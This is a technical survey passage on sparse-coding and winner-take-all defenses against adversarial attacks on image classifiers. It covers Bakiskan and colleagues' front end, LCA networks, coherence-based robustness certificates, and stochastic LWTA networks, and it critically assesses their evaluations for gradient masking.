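Bakiskan and colleagues knew how earlier preprocessing defenses had failed and designed attacks against their own defense, all using some form of BPDA. In the backward pass, they tried replacing the quantization step with either the identity or a smooth curve, and the smooth curve made the attack stronger. For the top-T step, they passed gradients through the 30 largest coefficients instead of only the 15 that the defense kept, so that the attacker could also use information about atoms that fell just outside the top 15.

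The number of restarts mattered most:

| Attack on the T = 15 front end, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 run of 1,000 steps | 57.13% |
| 10 runs of 40 steps | 46.89% |
| 10 runs, gradients through the top 30 | 44.55% |
| 100 runs | 38.43% |
| 100 runs, gradients through the top 30 | 37.33% |

Ten short runs of the attack lowered accuracy more than one run with more steps than all ten combined, so success depended heavily on where the attack started. Going from 10 runs to 100 lowered accuracy by another 8.5 points, and a thousand runs might have lowered it further. The wider gradient strengthened the attack at T = 15, but at T = 20 it weakened the 100-run attack by 4.6 points. Across six values of T, the lowest accuracy found ranged from 32.6% to 37.5% without a clear trend. After seeing these results, Bakiskan and colleagues chose T = 15, where accuracy was near the top of that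 range, as a good compromise between clean and robust accuracy.

They also ran some of the checks missing from the k-WTA evaluation. Accuracy fell to zero at large enough budgets. Averaging the gradient over 40 nearby points lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. That average covered a much smaller neighbourhood than Tramèr and colleagues used against k-WTA, with 40 samples instead of 20,000. Because it averaged gradients instead of comparing losses, it also depended on how well the smooth substitutes represent the jumps.

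Two attacks used only the model's final label. Both start from an image with a different label and move it towards the original while the label stays wrong. The boundary attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 3.04 to fool the front end, compared with 0.88 for the adversarially trained model. For HopSkipJump, a more recent attack of this type, the figures were 3.43 and 2.08.

These distances probably overstate the front end's robustness. A change within the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, and such changes fooled the front end on 56% of the images it had classified correctly. Most of those images therefore have an adversarial example much closer than either label-only attack's average distance. Both attacks probably missed the nearest examples often, though a few very distant examples could also have raised the averages.

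The last attack tested was ZOO, which changes one pixel at a time and estimates the gradient from the change in the scores. It succeeded on all 100 test images against each of the other models, but on only 7% of them against the front end. Changing one pixel rarely moves a coefficient across a threshold, so the scores usually don't change and the estimated gradient is zero. Bakiskan and colleagues acknowledge that ZOO's failure alone does not show that the defense is secure.

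### A transfer attack on the earlier version

The front end's 2020 predecessor kept 50 coefficients per patch and then randomly dropped 95% of them, during both training and inference. Bakiskan and colleagues added this step so that the decoder would learn to handle missing coefficients, and so that an atom the attacker had pushed into the top 50 would usually be dropped. The system averaged its predictions over ten random passes. Its clean accuracy was 80.06%, and the white-box attack, using EOT with 40 random draws per step, lowered this to 61.28%.

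A transfer attack lowered accuracy to 39.53%. The attacker keeps the defense's dictionary and encoder but trains a new decoder to reconstruct the image, followed by a new classifier. The encoder and new decoder together approximately reproduce their input, so BPDA with the identity function works well on this copy. The resulting adversarial examples transfer to the real system, where they corrupted the codes of more patches than the white-box attack did. Bakiskan and colleagues suggest that reconstructing the image gives the attacker better guidance.

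Even examples built on an adversarially trained classifier, without any knowledge of the front end, left only 57.76% accuracy. Two transfer attacks had therefore beaten the white-box one, a standard symptom of gradient masking. Bakiskan and colleagues also removed one component at a time and retrained the system:

| 2020 defense | Clean | White-box | Transfer from the reconstructing copy |
|---|---|---|---|
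| Complete | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| Without threshold and quantization | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
| Without random dropping | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
| Without the top-T rule | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |

The threshold and quantization added almost 23 points of robust accuracy under the white-box attack but only 1.6 under the strongest attack on each version, so most of their apparent benefit came from making gradients harder to use. The top-T rule added 16 points under the strongest attack on each version. Removing it also hurt clean accuracy, but the complete defense kept 49% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 36% without the rule. This is some of the better evidence that keeping few coefficients did more than mask gradients.

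The version without random dropping is the most relevant comparison for the 2021 front end because both are deterministic. The white-box attack lowered that version's accuracy by only 0.3 points, while the transfer attack cut it by more than half. The 2021 white-box attack was clearly much stronger, since it reached 37.33%, but the 2021 paper does not report the attack from a reconstructing copy. It mentions transfer attacks from many substitute models but tabulates no results for them.

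The 2020 defense also did well on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. It kept 65.45% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 59.46% for TRADES and 53.32% for ordinary adversarial training, and the reconstructing copy was again the strongest attack. The small training set of 9,469 images may have hurt adversarial training. In *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, a shorter version of the 2020 paper, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues conclude from the success of their transfer attack that more research is needed on adaptive attacks against new defenses.

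The designers ran all of these tests themselves, and Tramèr and colleagues' study of thirteen defenses came out before either version. Besides the reconstructing copy, an outside attacker should try smoothing the loss with wide noise and estimating its gradient from finite differences. Noise that covers the whole patch will push some coefficients across their thresholds, which ZOO's single-pixel changes rarely do. Square Attack also changes many pixels at once.

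Another missing test is a direct attack on the support. The projections are linear in the pixels, so an attacker can calculate which swaps are feasible in each patch and could then choose a combination that moves the image's code towards the code of an image with another label. Existing attacks search for such swaps only indirectly, through the classifier's loss.

### Competition between overlapping patterns

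Bakiskan and colleagues use sparse coding to learn the dictionary, but not to encode images. If an image contains one atom, every similar atom also has a large projection and may enter the top 15. The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) avoids this by minimizing the sparse-coding objective for each new image, with the dictionary fixed.

Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, describe the algorithm as a layer of units with internal states u₁ to u_N and outputs a₁ to a_N. For an input s and atoms φ₁ to φ_N, unit k's state changes over time as

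$$\tau\,\frac{du_k}{dt}=\varphi_k^\top s-\sum_{n\ne k}(\varphi_k^\top\varphi_n)\,a_n-u_k ,\qquad a_k=\max(u_k-\lambda,\,0).$$

The first term drives the unit according to how well its atom matches the input. The sum is inhibition from the other active units, weighted by how much their atoms overlap with φ_k. The last term makes the state decay, and the constant τ sets how fast the state changes. A unit produces output and inhibits others only when its state exceeds the threshold λ. The layer runs until the states settle.

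Suppose atoms 1 and 2 overlap by 0.8 and atom 3 is at right angles to both. The input contains atom 1 at strength 1.0 and atom 3 at strength 0.5, but no atom 2. With λ = 0.1, a top-2 rule and LCA give different codes:

| Atom | Strength in the input | Projection | Top 2 | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

The top-2 rule keeps an atom that is absent and discards one that is present. In LCA, unit 1 inhibits unit 2 by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which leaves unit 2 at 0.08, below the threshold. Unit 3 receives no inhibition because its atom doesn't overlap with the others.

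Atom 2's projection of 0.8 is entirely interference, which LCA estimates from the active units and subtracts. A k-winners-take-all layer or a top-T rule compares only the sizes of the values, so it can't separate a feature from interference of the same size. LCA also has no fixed number of winners, so an image with more structure can activate more units.

Subtracting interference has a cost when two similar atoms are both active. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.1 along the difference between atoms 1 and 2 would change their projections by only 0.03 each, in opposite directions. If both units are active, LCA changes their outputs by 0.16 each, five times as much. To separate similar atoms, it has to amplify the small differences between them, and an attacker can exploit this. The factor is 1/(1 − g) for an overlap of g, so it rises to 20 at an overlap of 0.95. (The next section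 gives conditions on the overlaps under which a sparse code provably stays stable.)

With this threshold, however, a unit's output starts from zero as its state passes λ, so LCA's code changes continuously with the input as long as the objective has a single best solution, which it usually does. This removes one cause of gradient masking. An attacker can compute gradients by differentiating through each of the layer's updates in turn.

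### Tests of competitive networks

Paiton and colleagues argue that competition forces an attacker to make more meaningful changes. When the input moves at right angles to a unit's weights, an ordinary ReLU unit's response stays the same, but an LCA unit's response usually falls because the move activates competitors. To activate an LCA unit, an attack therefore has to move the input towards the unit's atom, so the perturbation should start to look like that atom.

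Paiton and colleagues tested this on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They compared networks whose first layer was an LCA layer with control networks that used leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of negative inputs. They matched the networks for number of trainable weights, accuracy and confidence calibration. The attack had no limit on how much it could change the image. It followed the gradient towards a randomly chosen wrong label until the network gave that label 90% confidence. They then measured the distance between the altered image and the original.

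The LCA network required a larger average change in all but one of the two-layer comparisons. On MNIST, the altered digits often resembled the target digit. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and with deeper classifiers. Paiton and colleagues had predicted this because a deeper classifier depends less on any single LCA unit.

The experiment measures the distance between each original image and its adversarial version, but does not report accuracy under attack at a fixed perturbation limit. The attack stops at the first image that reaches 90% confidence and does not search for a closer one, so the network would also look more robust if the attack took a less direct path. Paiton and colleagues note that they did not study where the classifier's decision boundaries lie. An attack that minimizes the distance would test their claim better.

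Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial examples that fooled several ordinary networks did not fool a sparse-coding classifier (*Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning Transferable Examples*). They attributed this to the classifier's more general features and its feedback, which pulls a slightly altered input back towards the same code. But the examples were generated on other types of network, so the result is little evidence of how the classifier would fare against an attack aimed directly at it.

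Kim, Rego and colleagues copied biology more closely in *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples* (2020). Their system simulates retinal cells that turn the image into noisy electrical spikes, and sums the spikes over 128 milliseconds. A hierarchy of sparse-coding layers with lateral inhibition and feedback from higher layers then encodes the sums. Kim and colleagues claim that the system outperforms other defenses. A convincing white-box attack on it would need EOT for the noise, BPDA for the spikes, and gradients through the feedback.

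In *LCANets*, Teti, Kenyon and colleagues (2022) placed a convolutional LCA layer in front of standard image and video classifiers. They describe their attacks as the first to use full knowledge of a sparse-coding layer in a convolutional network. If so, no one had tested the earlier claims for such networks, including Kim and colleagues', with a full white-box attack. Garrett Kenyon co-wrote all three papers, so the group that proposed the earlier hypothesis also helped run the test that cast doubt on it.

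Teti's conference slides for *LCANets* describe the main comparison, which used UCF-101, a dataset of human action videos. The LCA network was competitive with the other models, including an adversarially trained one, under a query-based attack. It was not robust to PGD with full knowledge of the LCA layer. White-box attacks should be stronger than query-based ones when gradients work properly, so this result suggests that real adversarial examples existed close to the inputs and that the LCA layer did little to prevent attacks from finding them.

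The slides also state that attacks in earlier work, including that of Paiton and colleagues, had little or no knowledge of the sparse layer. This seems too harsh, since Paiton and colleagues describe following the gradient of the network that contains the LCA layer. The two results can also both be true. If a layer doubles the change needed to fool a network from 0.2 to 0.4, an attack allowed a change of 0.5 can still fool the network.

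Teti and colleagues found that LCANets were much more accurate than standard networks on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise. They now recommend combining the LCA layer with adversarial training instead of using it as a defense by itself, and they report that adding the layer further improves robustness.

Later work still reports gains without that combination. *LCANets++* (2023) uses LCA in several layers of an audio classifier and finds it more robust to noise and attacks than both LCANets and standard networks. Neither of those is robust to a strong white-box attack on images, so outperforming them is weak evidence of robustness. *WARP-LCA* (Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues, 2024) uses a second network to predict a good starting state for the competition, and reports codes that are sparser and more robust in recognition systems. It also discusses LCA with a hard threshold,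 which passes a unit's full state once it exceeds λ. This makes the code sparser but brings back the jumps, so an attacker may again need a smoothed loss. The settled code can also depend on the starting state, so an adaptive attack should target the predictor as well.

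## When a sparse code provably survives a perturbation

The evidence for the defenses so far is that attacks on them failed, and a stronger attack can overturn it. A proof that no perturbation of a given size changes the label rules out every attack of that size. Such proofs exist for sparse codes, but they require atoms that overlap little and inputs that leave a clear gap between the atoms in use and the rest.

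### Coherence and the support condition

The coherence of a dictionary is the largest overlap between any two of its atoms, all scaled to length one:

$$\mu = \max_{i\ne j}|d_i^\top d_j| .$$

The mutual coherence μ limits how much an active atom of strength 1 can interfere with any other atom's readout. An orthonormal wavelet basis has μ = 0. The pentagon in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues has μ = 0.81, because directions two places apart are nearly opposite.

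Suppose that an input x is a sum of k atoms with coefficients α_i, that S is the list of those atoms, and that an attacker adds a change e of ℓ2 length at most ε. The encoder keeps the k atoms whose correlations with the input are largest in magnitude. The correlation of atom j is

$$d_j^\top(x+e) = \alpha_j + \sum_{i\in S,\; i\ne j}\alpha_i\,(d_j^\top d_i) + d_j^\top e .$$

Write α_min and α_max for the smallest and largest magnitudes among the active coefficients. An active atom receives interference from the k − 1 others, at most μα_max from each, and the attacker can shift its correlation by at most ε. Its correlation is therefore at least α_min − (k−1)μα_max − ε in magnitude. An inactive atom has no coefficient of its own but receives interference from all k active atoms, so its correlation is at most kμα_max + ε. The encoder keeps the right atoms if the first number exceeds the second:

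$$\alpha_{\min} > (2k-1)\,\mu\,\alpha_{\max} + 2\varepsilon .$$

When μ = 0, only the 2ε term remains, which is the ℓ2 counterpart of Marzi and colleagues' signal-strength condition. *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (2018) proves a nearly identical condition for unperturbed inputs, with 2k in place of 2k − 1.

For five active atoms, all with coefficient 1, the condition becomes 1 > 9μ + 2ε:

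| Coherence μ | Worst-case interference, 9μ | ε must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.275 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.12 | 1.08 | no guarantee |

Unequal coefficients make matters worse. If the smallest is 0.5 instead of 1, a coherence of 0.05 leaves room only for ε below 0.025.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes that all the interference adds up in the worst direction, which rarely happens. The 2ε term is also larger than it needs to be, since one perturbation cannot change the inner products with two nearly orthogonal atoms by the full ε each. Replacing it with ε√(2+2μ) keeps the condition sufficient and raises the limit at μ = 0.05 from 0.275 to about 0.38.

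A better encoder helps only in some cases. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantee of Regularized $\ell_{1}$-Norm Minimization and Beyond* (2018) reports that Cai, Wang and Xu proved that minimizing the ℓ1 norm recovers every k-sparse signal if μ < 1/(2k−1), and that this limit cannot be raised. For k = 5 the limit is 0.111, so ℓ1 minimization has no general guarantee at a coherence of 0.12 either. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* (Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen, 2014) studies greedy encoders, which pick one atom at a time and remove its contribution before picking the next. For these encoders, the limit on μ rises towards 1/k, or 0.2 for k = 5, when the coefficients decay strongly from largest to smallest.

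### How few atoms the condition allows

Coherence cannot be arbitrarily low when a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions. The Welch bound gives the minimum for N atoms in n dimensions:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}} .$$

Bakiskan and colleagues' 2021 front end uses a dictionary of 500 atoms for patches of 48 numbers. Any dictionary of that size has a coherence of at least 0.137, so the support condition can hold for at most 4 active atoms. The front end keeps 15, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

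For very large dictionaries, the minimum coherence μ approaches 1/√n, so the number of active atoms can grow only in proportion to √n. With n = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the limit is 28 atoms. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) gets past this limit by assuming that the coefficients have random signs, so that interference partly cancels. With 1,000 atoms and μ = 0.02, its bound gives at least a 94% chance of recovering a code with 30 active atoms, whereas the worst-case condition fails at 26. However, the bound describes typical inputs, and an attacker can search for exceptions.

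### Comparing the limit with an image budget

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows a perturbation of ℓ2 length up to 1.74, over six times the 0.275 in the table. But the table assumes coefficients of 1, and the tolerated length scales in proportion to the coefficients, so a code with coefficients ten times larger tolerates a perturbation ten times longer.

Five nearly orthogonal atoms with coefficients of 1 make a signal of length about 2.2. A CIFAR-10 image whose values are all near 0.5 has a length of about 28. If five such atoms with equal coefficients made up that image, each coefficient would be about 12.4 and the limit would rise to 3.4, well above 1.74.

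However, most of that length is average brightness, which is little help in predicting the label. If the values vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.25, the rest of the image has a length of about 13.9, and the limit falls to 1.70. Five atoms are also far too few to represent a photograph. With 50 atoms with equal coefficients, each coefficient would be about 2.0, and the limit would be only 0.98 even if the dictionary's atoms didn't overlap.

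### The encoder gap

Real images are not exact sums of a few atoms, so a guarantee that assumes they are cannot certify a real classifier. The stability proof in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (Romano, Aberdam and colleagues, 2018) has this limitation. Romano and colleagues treated the forward pass of a convolutional network as a series of thresholding steps that estimate sparse codes, and proved that replacing each step with ℓ1 minimization makes the network more stable. The proof assumes that the data come from a known sparse model. They acknowledge that this assumption does not hold in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR images, where the ℓ1 version did better against the fast gradient sign method.

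Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, replaced this assumption with a quantity measurable on a given image. Their encoder finds the code α that minimizes the sparse-coding objective from the previous section, in which λ weights the penalty on large coefficients. A linear classifier then scores the labels from α. They learn the dictionary and the classifier together from labeled images.

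When the code minimizes its objective, every active atom has a correlation of magnitude exactly λ with the residual, the part of the image that the code leaves unexplained. An inactive atom has a correlation of magnitude at most λ and becomes active only if a perturbation pushes it past that level. The encoder gap τ_s(x) measures how far the inactive atoms are from becoming active. It is the (s+1)th smallest value, across all atoms, of λ minus the magnitude of the atom's correlation with the residual. All but s atoms are therefore at least τ_s away from entering the code.

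The three-atom example from the previous section shows how small the gap can be. With λ = 0.1, the code was (0.9, 0, 0.4), so the residual contains 0.1 of atom 1 and 0.1 of atom 3. Atom 2, which overlaps atom 1 by 0.8, has a correlation of 0.08 with this residual and would enter the code if the correlation reached 0.1. The gap for s = 2 is therefore 0.02, for an input of length 1.12.

The number s can exceed the number of active atoms. A larger s lets the analyst ignore atoms that are close to entering the code, which widens the gap but requires allowing for a code with more active atoms. In the example, s = 3 would remove the need for a gap. This is impossible when a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, because the guarantee fails before s reaches the total number of atoms.

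### The robustness certificate

Let ρ be the margin, the amount by which the predicted label's score exceeds the runner-up's, and let c_W be the largest distance between the weight vectors of two labels. Sulam and colleagues prove that no perturbation of ℓ2 length up to ε changes the label if

$$\varepsilon \le \min\left\{\frac{\tau_s(x)}{2},\; \frac{\rho\,\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{c_W}\right\}.$$

The constant η_s, the restricted isometry constant, measures how far any s atoms of the dictionary are from being orthogonal.

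The proof first shows that a perturbation of length ε moves the reconstruction Dα by at most ε. The residual is the image minus the reconstruction, so an atom's correlation with it changes by at most 2ε, and atoms with a gap above 2ε stay inactive. The old and new codes therefore draw on the same set of at most s atoms, and their difference is at most ε/√(1−η_s) long. Multiplying this bound by c_W limits how much the difference between any two labels' scores can change, and the predicted label stays the same as long as this limit is smaller than the margin.

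The earlier LCA example reaches this bound on the code. A perturbation of length 0.1 changed the outputs of two overlapping atoms by 0.16 each, or 0.22 in total length, and 0.1/√(1−0.8) is also 0.22. The gap condition is looser. In the three-atom example, it allows a perturbation of 0.01, but activating atom 2 requires a perturbation of at least 0.033.

η_s is impractical to compute exactly for a large dictionary, but it is at most (s−1)μ, where μ is the dictionary's coherence. At μ = 0.05, this bound is useful only up to s = 20. Sulam and colleagues use a tighter bound, the Babel function, which sums an atom's overlaps with the s−1 atoms that overlap it most.

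### Certified accuracy on MNIST

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model provably classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a given size. It is a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy, unlike accuracy under attack.

Sulam and colleagues first checked the certificate on synthetic data from a dictionary of 120 atoms in 100 dimensions, with a coherence of 0.054. PGD changed no labels within the certified radius, as the proof guarantees, and the radius was somewhat conservative.

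They then trained models with 256 atoms on MNIST, certified 200 test digits, and described the certified accuracy as comparable to that of randomized smoothing, the noise-averaging method. With 200 digits, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the test could not detect a small difference. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, but it needs many evaluations per image, allows a small chance of error (0.01% in this test), and requires a different smoothed model for each noise level. The sparse-coding certificate is deterministic and takes little computation once the code is known.

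The certified radii are small. An inactive atom is never more than λ from entering the code, so the radius cannot exceed λ/2, which is 0.10 and 0.15 for the two models. If the digits have length one, as the theory assumes, 0.15 corresponds to a perturbation of length about 1.4 on an MNIST image with pixels from 0 to 1. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 allows perturbations of length up to 5.6. Raising λ would raise the cap, but it would also make the code cruder and reduce accuracy.

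An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 256 atoms do not have to overlap, and training penalized overlap. The experiment is therefore a poor test of dictionaries whose atoms must overlap. The certificate also applies only to the code that exactly minimizes the encoder's objective. Sulam and colleagues trained with 25 steps of an approximate solver but computed the exact code for certification. The guarantee would not automatically apply to a competitive layer that stops after a fixed number of updates.

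### The generalization bound

Their other main result concerns images that the model has not seen. It bounds the difference between the average worst-case loss on m training images and the same average over the whole population. Up to logarithmic factors, the main term is

$$b\,\sqrt{\frac{(d+1)\,p}{m}},$$

where b is the largest possible loss, d the number of pixels and p the number of atoms. The theorem requires an encoder gap above 2ε on every training image and a minimum number of images that grows as the gap approaches 2ε. The attacker's budget otherwise enters only through a term that shrinks as 1/m, so robustness adds little to the number of images required.

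With 784 pixels and 256 atoms, the full expression exceeds b, and so guarantees nothing, unless the training set has more than three million images. MNIST's training set has 60,000. The certificate does not depend on this bound because it applies to one image at a time.

### From sparse codes to ReLU networks

*Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) extended the certificate to ordinary ReLU networks. An inactive ReLU's exact distance from switching on is the magnitude of its negative input divided by the length of its weight vector. For a given image, the method picks a set of units in each layer that are far from switching on and ignores them. The smaller network that remains behaves identically near that image, and its smaller weight matrices usually amplify perturbations less. In typical settings, the bound on amplification improved two-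 to threefold.

Muthukumar and Sulam compared their certificate with two others, FastLip and RecurJac, on networks with two hidden layers of 500 units. RecurJac certified the most images on networks trained without special regularization. When training pushed each layer's weight vectors towards orthogonality, their certificate was the best on MNIST and among the best on SVHN, and it took much less time. They acknowledge that their generalization bound is vacuous for networks with many more weights than training images.

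The guarantee covers only smaller perturbations in deeper layers. If each layer can double a perturbation and tolerates a change of 0.5 in its own input, the first layer tolerates a change of 0.5 in the network's input, the second 0.25, and the tenth only about 0.001.

### Why deep top-k networks fall outside the guarantees

A ReLU unit's output rises from zero when it switches on, so a unit close to switching on does little damage. Muthukumar and Sulam can therefore leave such a unit in the smaller network and still bound its effect. The sparse-coding certificate allows the same thing through a larger choice of s. A top-k layer does not, because a unit's output jumps from zero to its full value when it enters the top k, as in the two-unit tie that moved a k-winners-take-all output from +3.00 to −3.03. No finite bound on amplification covers that jump, so a similar proof would have to rule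 out every swap of winners.

For a single layer, the smallest perturbation that swaps one atom for another is as easy to calculate as it is for Bakiskan and colleagues' front end. Under an ℓ2 budget, swapping two orthogonal atoms requires a perturbation with norm equal to the gap between their correlations divided by √2, so a gap of 0.02 requires a norm of about 0.014.

Large layers almost always contain very near ties. In Xiao and colleagues' widest layers, which keep 6,553 values, the last winner and the first loser would typically differ by about 0.0001 standard deviations if the values followed a normal distribution. The coherence condition would require the layer's weight patterns to overlap by less than 1/13,105. It would also require the layer's input to be a sum of those patterns, which ordinary training does not ensure. If a perturbation swaps the last winner and the first loser,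 the label may not change, because that depends on how later layers weight the two units, but the support proofs no longer apply.

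## Adding sparsity to adversarially trained networks

There is no proof that a deep network is robust when it picks winners in every layer, so such a network needs another source of robustness. Two defenses combine sparse activations with adversarial training. In stochastic local winner-takes-all (LWTA) networks, units compete in small blocks, and each block draws its winner at random. In 2021, Panousis and colleagues claimed 82.60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained version. That is well above the top score of 73.71% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, but no other group appears to have tested this defense.

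The second defense, MeanSparse (2024), replaces feature values close to their average with that average. It seemed to raise the robust accuracy of some of the most robust networks by one to three percentage points, but an attack using BPDA removed the whole gain on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Drawing a winner in each block

An LWTA layer divides its units into blocks of U units. Each unit multiplies the layer's input by its weights, as usual, to get a value h. The block turns its values into probabilities, draws one winner and sets the other units to zero:

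$$q_u = \frac{e^{h_u}}{\sum_{v=1}^{U} e^{h_v}}, \qquad y_u = \begin{cases} h_u & \text{if unit } u \text{ wins,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a block has two units with values 2.0 and 0.5, the first wins 82% of the time and the block's output is (2.0, 0). Otherwise the output is (0, 0.5). Unlike stochastic activation pruning (SAP), the layer does not scale up the value it keeps. A negative value can also pass through, because one unit has to win even when all the values are negative.

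Scaling up the values makes the outcome less random. If both were four times larger, at 8.0 and 2.0, the first unit would win 99.8% of the time.

With blocks of two, half of the units are active on every input, compared with a tenth in most of the k-WTA networks that Xiao and colleagues tested. Larger blocks make the code sparser but can make the classifier less accurate. When Panousis and colleagues increased the block size from two units to four in one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on clean images fell from 87.2% to 51.0%. They suspected that the network was too small, since one layer had only 16 units, of which 4 were active with the larger blocks.

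Their first design has a second source of randomness. The network learns a probability for keeping each connection, or each block of filters in a convolutional layer, and uses these probabilities to sample which ones to keep on every pass. A prior called the Indian buffet process favours keeping only a few.

### Training through a random choice

A random draw has no useful derivative, so ordinary training cannot adjust the winning probabilities. Panousis and colleagues treat the winners as hidden random variables and use variational training, which fits the probabilities together with the weights. Leaving out the learned connections, the network minimizes

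$$\sum_{i} \mathrm{CE}\big(y_i, f(x_i;\hat\xi)\big) + \sum_{b} \mathrm{KL}\big(q_b \,\|\, \text{uniform}\big).$$

The first sum is the usual classification loss, computed with one random set of winners ξ̂. The second sum is a penalty that measures how far each block's winning probabilities are from equal. For the block with chances of 82% and 18%, the penalty is 0.22, and it would rise to 0.69 if the same unit always won. The penalty therefore discourages values so large that the competition becomes predictable.

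During training, a soft choice replaces the draw:

$$\hat\xi_u = \mathrm{softmax}_u\!\left(\frac{\log q_u + g_u}{\tau}\right),$$

where g_u is random noise and τ is a temperature. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to one unit, but gradients can still reach the probabilities. This method is known as the Gumbel-softmax trick. Once training ends, the network makes real draws.

### More than 80% without adversarial training

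In their first paper, Panousis and colleagues trained most networks on clean images alone. They also trained a few on images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the weakest common form of adversarial training. These are the CIFAR-10 results for one small network at a budget of 0.031, with two units per block and randomly drawn connections in the LWTA versions:

| Network | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
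|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 86.4% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| LWTA | 86.9% | 81.4% | 86.0% |
| ReLU, FGSM training | 78.0% | 20.0% | 38.0% |
| LWTA, FGSM training | 83.0% | 82.5% | 87.0% |

These figures are hard to believe. The best CIFAR-10 result from 2021 on RobustBench is 66.56%, from a much larger network with adversarial training and extra data. Adversarial training also added only 1.1 points to the LWTA network's accuracy against PGD, which would be expected if the network trained on clean images were already robust, or if the attack had failed.

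The Carlini–Wagner results favour the second explanation. After FGSM training, the LWTA network scored four points higher under attack than on clean images, which could happen if the attack had no effect and was run on a smaller sample of test images. The same attack reduced Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network to 8% accuracy, although RobustBench lists 44.04% for that network at a budget of 8/255. The attack was therefore probably not limited to the usual budget, in which case it should have defeated almost any classifier.

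On MNIST, Panousis and colleagues separated sparsity from randomness by also testing blocks in which the largest value always wins. For one of their four networks, accuracy under PGD was:

| Version | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 8.2% |
| Largest value wins | 30.2% |
| Largest value wins, random connections | 89.0% |
| Random winner | 90.0% |
| Random winner, random connections | 93.5% |

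Sparsity alone raised accuracy by 22 points, and adding either kind of randomness raised it by about 60 more. Across all four networks, replacing ReLUs with deterministic competition changed accuracy by −7.9 to +29.5 points. Learning which connections to keep may have had some effect of its own, but two different kinds of randomness gave similar results, which suggests that noise was hindering the attack.

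Panousis and colleagues plotted each network's scores for one image as PGD progressed. The ReLU network's scores changed steadily, whereas the LWTA network's fluctuated slightly without a trend. They concluded that the attacker was "completely obstructed" from using gradient information. They also found that PGD barely changed how often each unit won. They took this as a sign that the blocks encode patterns that resist attack, but a failed attack would also leave the winners unchanged.

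### The adversarially trained version

The second paper, *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021), uses PGD for adversarial training and drops the random connections. Its convolutional layers draw a new winner at every position in the image, whereas in the first paper one feature map won everywhere. The networks are WideResNet-34s, a standard architecture, in three widths, and the perturbation budget is 8/255.

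| Width | Activation | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU | 74.04% | 49.24% | – |
| 1 | LWTA | 87.00% | 81.87% | 74.71% |
| 5 | ReLU | 83.95% | 54.36% | – |
| 5 | LWTA | 91.88% | 83.40% | 81.22% |
| 10 | ReLU | 85.41% | 55.78% | – |
| 10 | LWTA | 92.26% | 84.30% | 82.60% |

The best competing defense that Panousis and colleagues listed had an accuracy of 65.88%. They claimed almost 17 points more for their widest LWTA network, which they trained without the extra images that the competing defense used. The claimed accuracy is still almost nine points above the RobustBench record, which was set by a far larger network trained with 300 million synthetic images.

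The gain in clean accuracy is also suspicious. Adversarial training normally lowers accuracy on clean images, yet switching to LWTA raised it by 13 points in the narrowest network. The random choice of winners may have caused PGD to produce weak adversarial examples during training. The network would then have trained on images nearly as easy as clean ones, as probably happened when Xiao and colleagues combined k-WTA with adversarial training.

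### How the attacks handled the random winners

AutoAttack's standard version assumes that a network always gives the same output for the same input. Panousis and colleagues therefore also ran a version of APGD, AutoAttack's PGD with automatic step sizes, that averaged 20 gradients at each step. One of the two loss functions they used, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), does not depend on the overall scale of the scores. With DLR, the widest network's accuracy fell to 79.00%, 3.6 points below the headline figure. This is the lowest accuracy they reported for that network, and so the better estimate of its robustness, although they called the decrease negligible.

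In the narrowest network, the averaged attacks left accuracy at 79.67% and 76.15%, while AutoAttack without averaging lowered it to 74.71%. The paper does not break the results down by attack, but if Square Attack, the query-based part of AutoAttack, made the difference, then a black-box attack beat a white-box one, which again suggests gradient masking.

Twenty gradients may also be too few. Averaging n independent gradients reduces their noise by a factor of √n, or about 4.5 for 20. If the noise in a single gradient were ten times as large as the signal, averaging 20 would leave the noise more than twice as large as the signal. An attacker would need about 1,000 gradients to reduce the noise to a third of the signal.

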